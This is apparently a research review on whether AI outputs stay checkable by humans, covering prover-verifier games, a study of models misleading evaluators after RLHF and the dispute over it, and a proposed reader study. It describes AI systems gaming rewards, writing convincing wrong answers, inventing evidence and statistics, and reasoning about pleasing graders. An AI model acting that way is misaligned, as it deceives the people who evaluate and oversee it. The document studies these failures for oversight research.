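The sneaky prover supplies the verifier with difficult wrong solutions. A trick that works in one round goes into the training data for the next verifier, which learns to reject it. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives two sneaky solutions to a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father's correct age is 45. The solution from the first round contains the error 5 × 9 = 36. The solution from the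 third round multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and does the rest of the arithmetic correctly, which makes the father 75.

The ideal result is a verifier that accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the game has these properties, but the proof allows the prover to be any function. With real models, they could test only a few kinds of attack. Later verifiers took longer to fool, and larger ones were harder to fool.

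### What people could check in 45 seconds

In the main human test, 75 people judged whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. They made 15,983 judgments and never learned whether they were right. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four people who did no better than chance.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover only to reach correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible, although the answers were usually right. People took longer to judge these solutions and, according to OpenAI, made nearly twice as many errors as on solutions from before training. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

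These solutions are unreadable but not alien in the sense used here. The reward came from an answer key, so there was no judge to fool, and training did improve the answers. Readability probably declined because the reward did not depend on it. Unreadable text is therefore not enough to show that a policy has learned to exploit a judge.

The helpful prover's solutions became easier to check from round to round. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as the solutions from before training. The prover's accuracy improved about half as much as it did with training on correct answers alone. The researchers call the lost accuracy a *legibility tax*.

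The result depends on the verifier's size. Training worked similarly with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by computation, but became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than the low end of that range. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father began with a long series of promises to introduce useful notations and labels, then turned the ages into dollars and answered 385. This looks like the unreadable kind of alien strategy, but one sample isn't enough to tell whether the odd phrases raised the score.

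A verifier as large as the prover also led to solutions that were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

Evidence about the other provers is weaker. It comes from a pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed, in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds. Fatigue could explain the drop, although practice should have improved their accuracy. The pilot also included a prover whose only reward was the verifier's score, a form of direct judging in which the researchers retrain the judge each round. The verifier became harder to fool in most tests, but people were not significantly better at judging the prover's later solutions. A more robust judge may therefore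 not be enough to make text easier for people to check.

Kirchner and colleagues compare their game to consultancy because the verifier never sees both sides together. But they reward a helpful prover for being correct, while a consultant has to defend whatever answer it is given. The improvement in legibility is therefore not evidence that consultancy would have the same effect.

### Can a separate model write the explanation?

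Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might shrink if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for a reader. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with a solver and a *translator* of 7 billion parameters each and a verifier of 1.5 billion. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, as a consultant must keep an assigned one, and make the solution convincing to the verifier. But it lost reward for making a wrong answer especially convincing.

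The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. It was 56.9 per cent accurate, compared with 57.0 for the solver and 22.3 for a prover trained in the ordinary game. That last figure may exaggerate the benefit of separating the two jobs, because the prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, as Kim and Lee acknowledge. They found that the translations became shorter and better structured in later rounds, but did not test them on human readers.

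A translation can help someone check an answer without showing how the solver reached it. If the solver used a flawed method but happened to get the right answer, the translation could still be a clean proof. That may be acceptable if only the answer matters, but it would hide the solver's method from a developer looking for strange strategies.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) also found a conflict between ability and legibility, in a comparison of twelve reasoning models. It tested how well weaker models could finish a task when given part of a stronger model's reasoning. Across 84,000 pieces of reasoning, those from the best-performing models were among the least useful to the weaker ones. This measure also predicted how well weak models could verify mathematical and logical reasoning, but was less informative for reasoning based on facts. The test takes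 few resources to run, but another model's ability to continue a text is only indirect evidence that a person could follow it.

### When people accept wrong answers

Readable work can still mislead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes people worse at judging a model's work. The study used rewards meant to imitate human approval, then measured the effect on real people.

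In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose one of two answers to a question about a QuALITY passage and argued for it, as in direct judging. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on similar arguments, collected by Khan and colleagues, and the other on people's preferences between chatbot answers. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers who could see the passage but had only three minutes for each question. A typical passage has about 5,000 tokens and takes roughly 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators had to rely partly on the model's argument.

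In the programming task, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. A pilot had shown that people often check programs with a few simple tests of their own. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
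| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase.

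In the top row, training left the evaluators less accurate than a coin toss. Their error rate rose by more than their approval rate, so they must also have rejected more correct answers. If the model's accuracy had not changed, accepting more wrong answers would account for 10.8 points of the increase in errors, and rejecting more correct ones for 4.8.

Evaluators reported that the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent after training and contained subtler fallacies. The model had also invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and the evidence it invented afterwards was more convincing. In one case, it supported a claim about publishers' income with made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The model also selected real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even someone who checked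 them against the text.

The code became harder to read. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions, which split a task into named parts, and more complicated branching. In one example, the earlier program put its main rule in a short function where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The later program used nested loops instead, and evaluators resorted to writing tests. The program passed all of these tests but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's full tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier program.

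The reward came from running the code, so training could not have favoured tangled code for its effect on a reader. The code may have become tangled because the model added special cases to pass easy tests, or because it drifted away from the human programs it had first learned to imitate. Either way, a programmer with enough time could work out why a wrong program passes two easy tests, so the strategy is human-understandable even though the code is not legible within ten minutes.

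#### The dispute over the evidence

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the original paper's code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They call their evidence "not comprehensive" in the forum post *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, and they do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

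Their criticism considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes people worse judges. It does less to weaken the narrower claim that a policy trained on a flawed reward can learn to write things that mislead people, since people who read these policies' outputs did accept more wrong answers. How often this happens in well-run training remains uncertain.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some evidence in the same direction. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the top rating from an evaluator, a 48 per cent increase. In a marketplace scenario, the model also made more unverified claims, used more empty rhetoric and vague wording, and more often misled with true statements. But these results do not show whether people would believe the false claims, which is what Wen and colleagues tried to measure.

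### What the cheaper tests can find

Experiments with human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers usually rely on cheaper tests. Reading transcripts is the most flexible of these because the reader doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. It quickly exposes gibberish, repetition and invented policies. But a small sample can miss rare tricks. If a trick appears in 5 per cent of outputs, 30 transcripts have a 79 per cent chance of including at least one example. If it appears in 1 per cent, the chance is 26 per cent.

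A reader may also see the trick and not recognise it. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model can be misled like anyone else. An answer key helps because the reader can ask why the judge accepted an answer known to be wrong. But even a careful reader can only guess which words caused the judge's verdict.

A model's private reasoning sometimes reveals more than its final text. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment with a frontier-scale model in which 27 per cent of episodes contained signs of reasoning about how to please the grader, yet the model appeared about as aligned in the usual behavioural audits as it had before training. Such reasoning is useful evidence when it appears, but its absence proves little, because a policy can learn a habit that raises its score without reasoning about the judge.

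Automatic detectors have a similar limitation. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. This kind of probe had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this study.

Counting verified evidence takes little effort wherever a source text exists, since a program can check every quotation. Counting would catch invented quotations like those in the reading task, and it can show a broad change in how a policy argues, such as the drop in quoting that Arnesen and colleagues found in consultants. As in the reading game, it can't show whether a quotation is relevant, who said it or what the writer left out. It is also of little use for mathematics or essays, where there is often nothing to quote.

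A second judge helps to find strategies that depend on one model's quirks. In the reading game, for example, the two judges' win rates matched far less closely for consultants than for debaters. A strategy that fails with the second judge probably depends on the first judge's quirks, unless the second judge is bad at the task and rejects sound arguments as well. A strategy that succeeds with both may be a good argument, or it may exploit an error that both judges share, as did the refusals that deceived several judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

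That second judge can be a person. In the programming task of Wen and colleagues, the two easy tests correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The full tests correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. The easy tests, which supplied the reward, imitated human judgment well partly because they missed the same mistakes. A more useful second judge would have something the training judge lacked, such as the whole story, the answer key or much more time.

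None of these tests directly measures whether people can explain why a strategy succeeds. A better test is to show readers two texts and ask which one the judge preferred. If they do no better than chance while the judge's preferences are consistent, something is affecting the judge that people do not see. Both texts should defend the same answer, because otherwise a reader who knows the story could often predict the verdict just by picking the text with the correct answer.

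A strategy can be dishonest even when readers can predict whether it will work. Readers might learn that the judge tends to pick confident arguments and predict its verdicts almost perfectly, even when those arguments are false. They might also notice that the longer text usually wins but not know why. The deletion test described earlier would check readers' explanations as well as their predictions.

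### A study with human readers

A study of all three protocols could use QuALITY stories, because the questions about them have known answers and a program can check quotations against the text. Researchers would train policies by direct judging, consultancy and debate under the matched conditions described earlier, with several runs of each so that one unusual run could not determine the result. They would keep the starting model as a fourth policy for comparison.

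Readers would see opening arguments from every policy, one at a time, without knowing how the researchers had trained each policy. This would separate the effect of debate training on a policy's writing from the help readers get from seeing both sides. Another group would judge complete debates to measure that help.

Half of the arguments should defend correct answers and half wrong ones. This is easy to arrange for consultants and debaters, because the researchers assign their sides, but a directly judged policy chooses its own answer. The researchers could sample several of its arguments on each question and keep one for a correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Kirchner and colleagues balanced their sample in a similar way, but they had to leave out about a third of the problems in each round because those had only correct or only wrong solutions. The comparison would therefore cover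 only questions that the policy sometimes answers correctly and sometimes gets wrong.

Separate groups of readers would do three tasks:

- Decide whether the answer is correct, and say how confident they are.
- Predict which of two arguments for the same answer the training judge preferred.
- Mark the passage that they think most affected the judge, which the researchers then delete before running the judge again.

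For the first task, the researchers should report how often readers accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* keeps these two rates separate because a person can make a mistake even on a prescribed check, and an honest model can fail to answer a fair question. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish readers who accept every answer from readers who reject every answer.

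For the third task, the researchers should also delete a random passage of the same length from each argument. Any deletion might lower the judge's confidence, so the marked passage matters only if removing it lowers confidence more than removing the random one does.

The two 2024 studies suggest other precautions. No reader should see the same question twice, and readers should see the policies in random order, because the order of the rounds spoiled the pilot by Kirchner and colleagues. Some readers should have three minutes and others as long as they want. If extra time restores readers' accuracy, the text is slow to check; otherwise it may be misleading or impossible to follow.

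Such a study is feasible. With a conventional 5 per cent significance test, detecting a difference between 60 and 70 per cent accuracy four times out of five takes about 350 independent judgments per policy on each task. Four policies and three tasks would require 4,200 judgments, or about 210 hours at three minutes each. Wen and colleagues used 150 hours. The untimed readings and complete debates would add to the total, and more judgments would be needed because those made by the same person tend to be similar.

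| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Readers predict the judge's preferences better for consultants than for directly judged policies, and their marked passages matter more | Consultancy makes strategies easier to explain |
| Readers predict consultants' success well but accept more of their wrong answers | Consultants learn tricks that people understand but still fall for |
| Readers predict consultants' success worse than the starting model's, and a second judge disagrees with the first | Consultants learn quirks of the training judge |
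| Complete debates lead to accurate verdicts, but readers cannot predict which openings the judge prefers | Debate protects the verdict without making the strategies easier to explain |
| Readers judge debaters' openings more accurately even without the opponent's speech | Training against an opponent improves the writing itself |

Several of these results could occur together. A finding that the protocols made no difference would mean little unless the policies had learned strategies fitted to the judge. The researchers should therefore train until at least the directly judged policy's reward rises while its accuracy stalls or falls, and test readers on versions from before and after that point. As few samples as Arnesen and colleagues used in their reading game would probably not be enough. Longer training would give the rare, unreadable strategies a chance to appear, and tests with readers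 could then show whether any of the three protocols prevents them.
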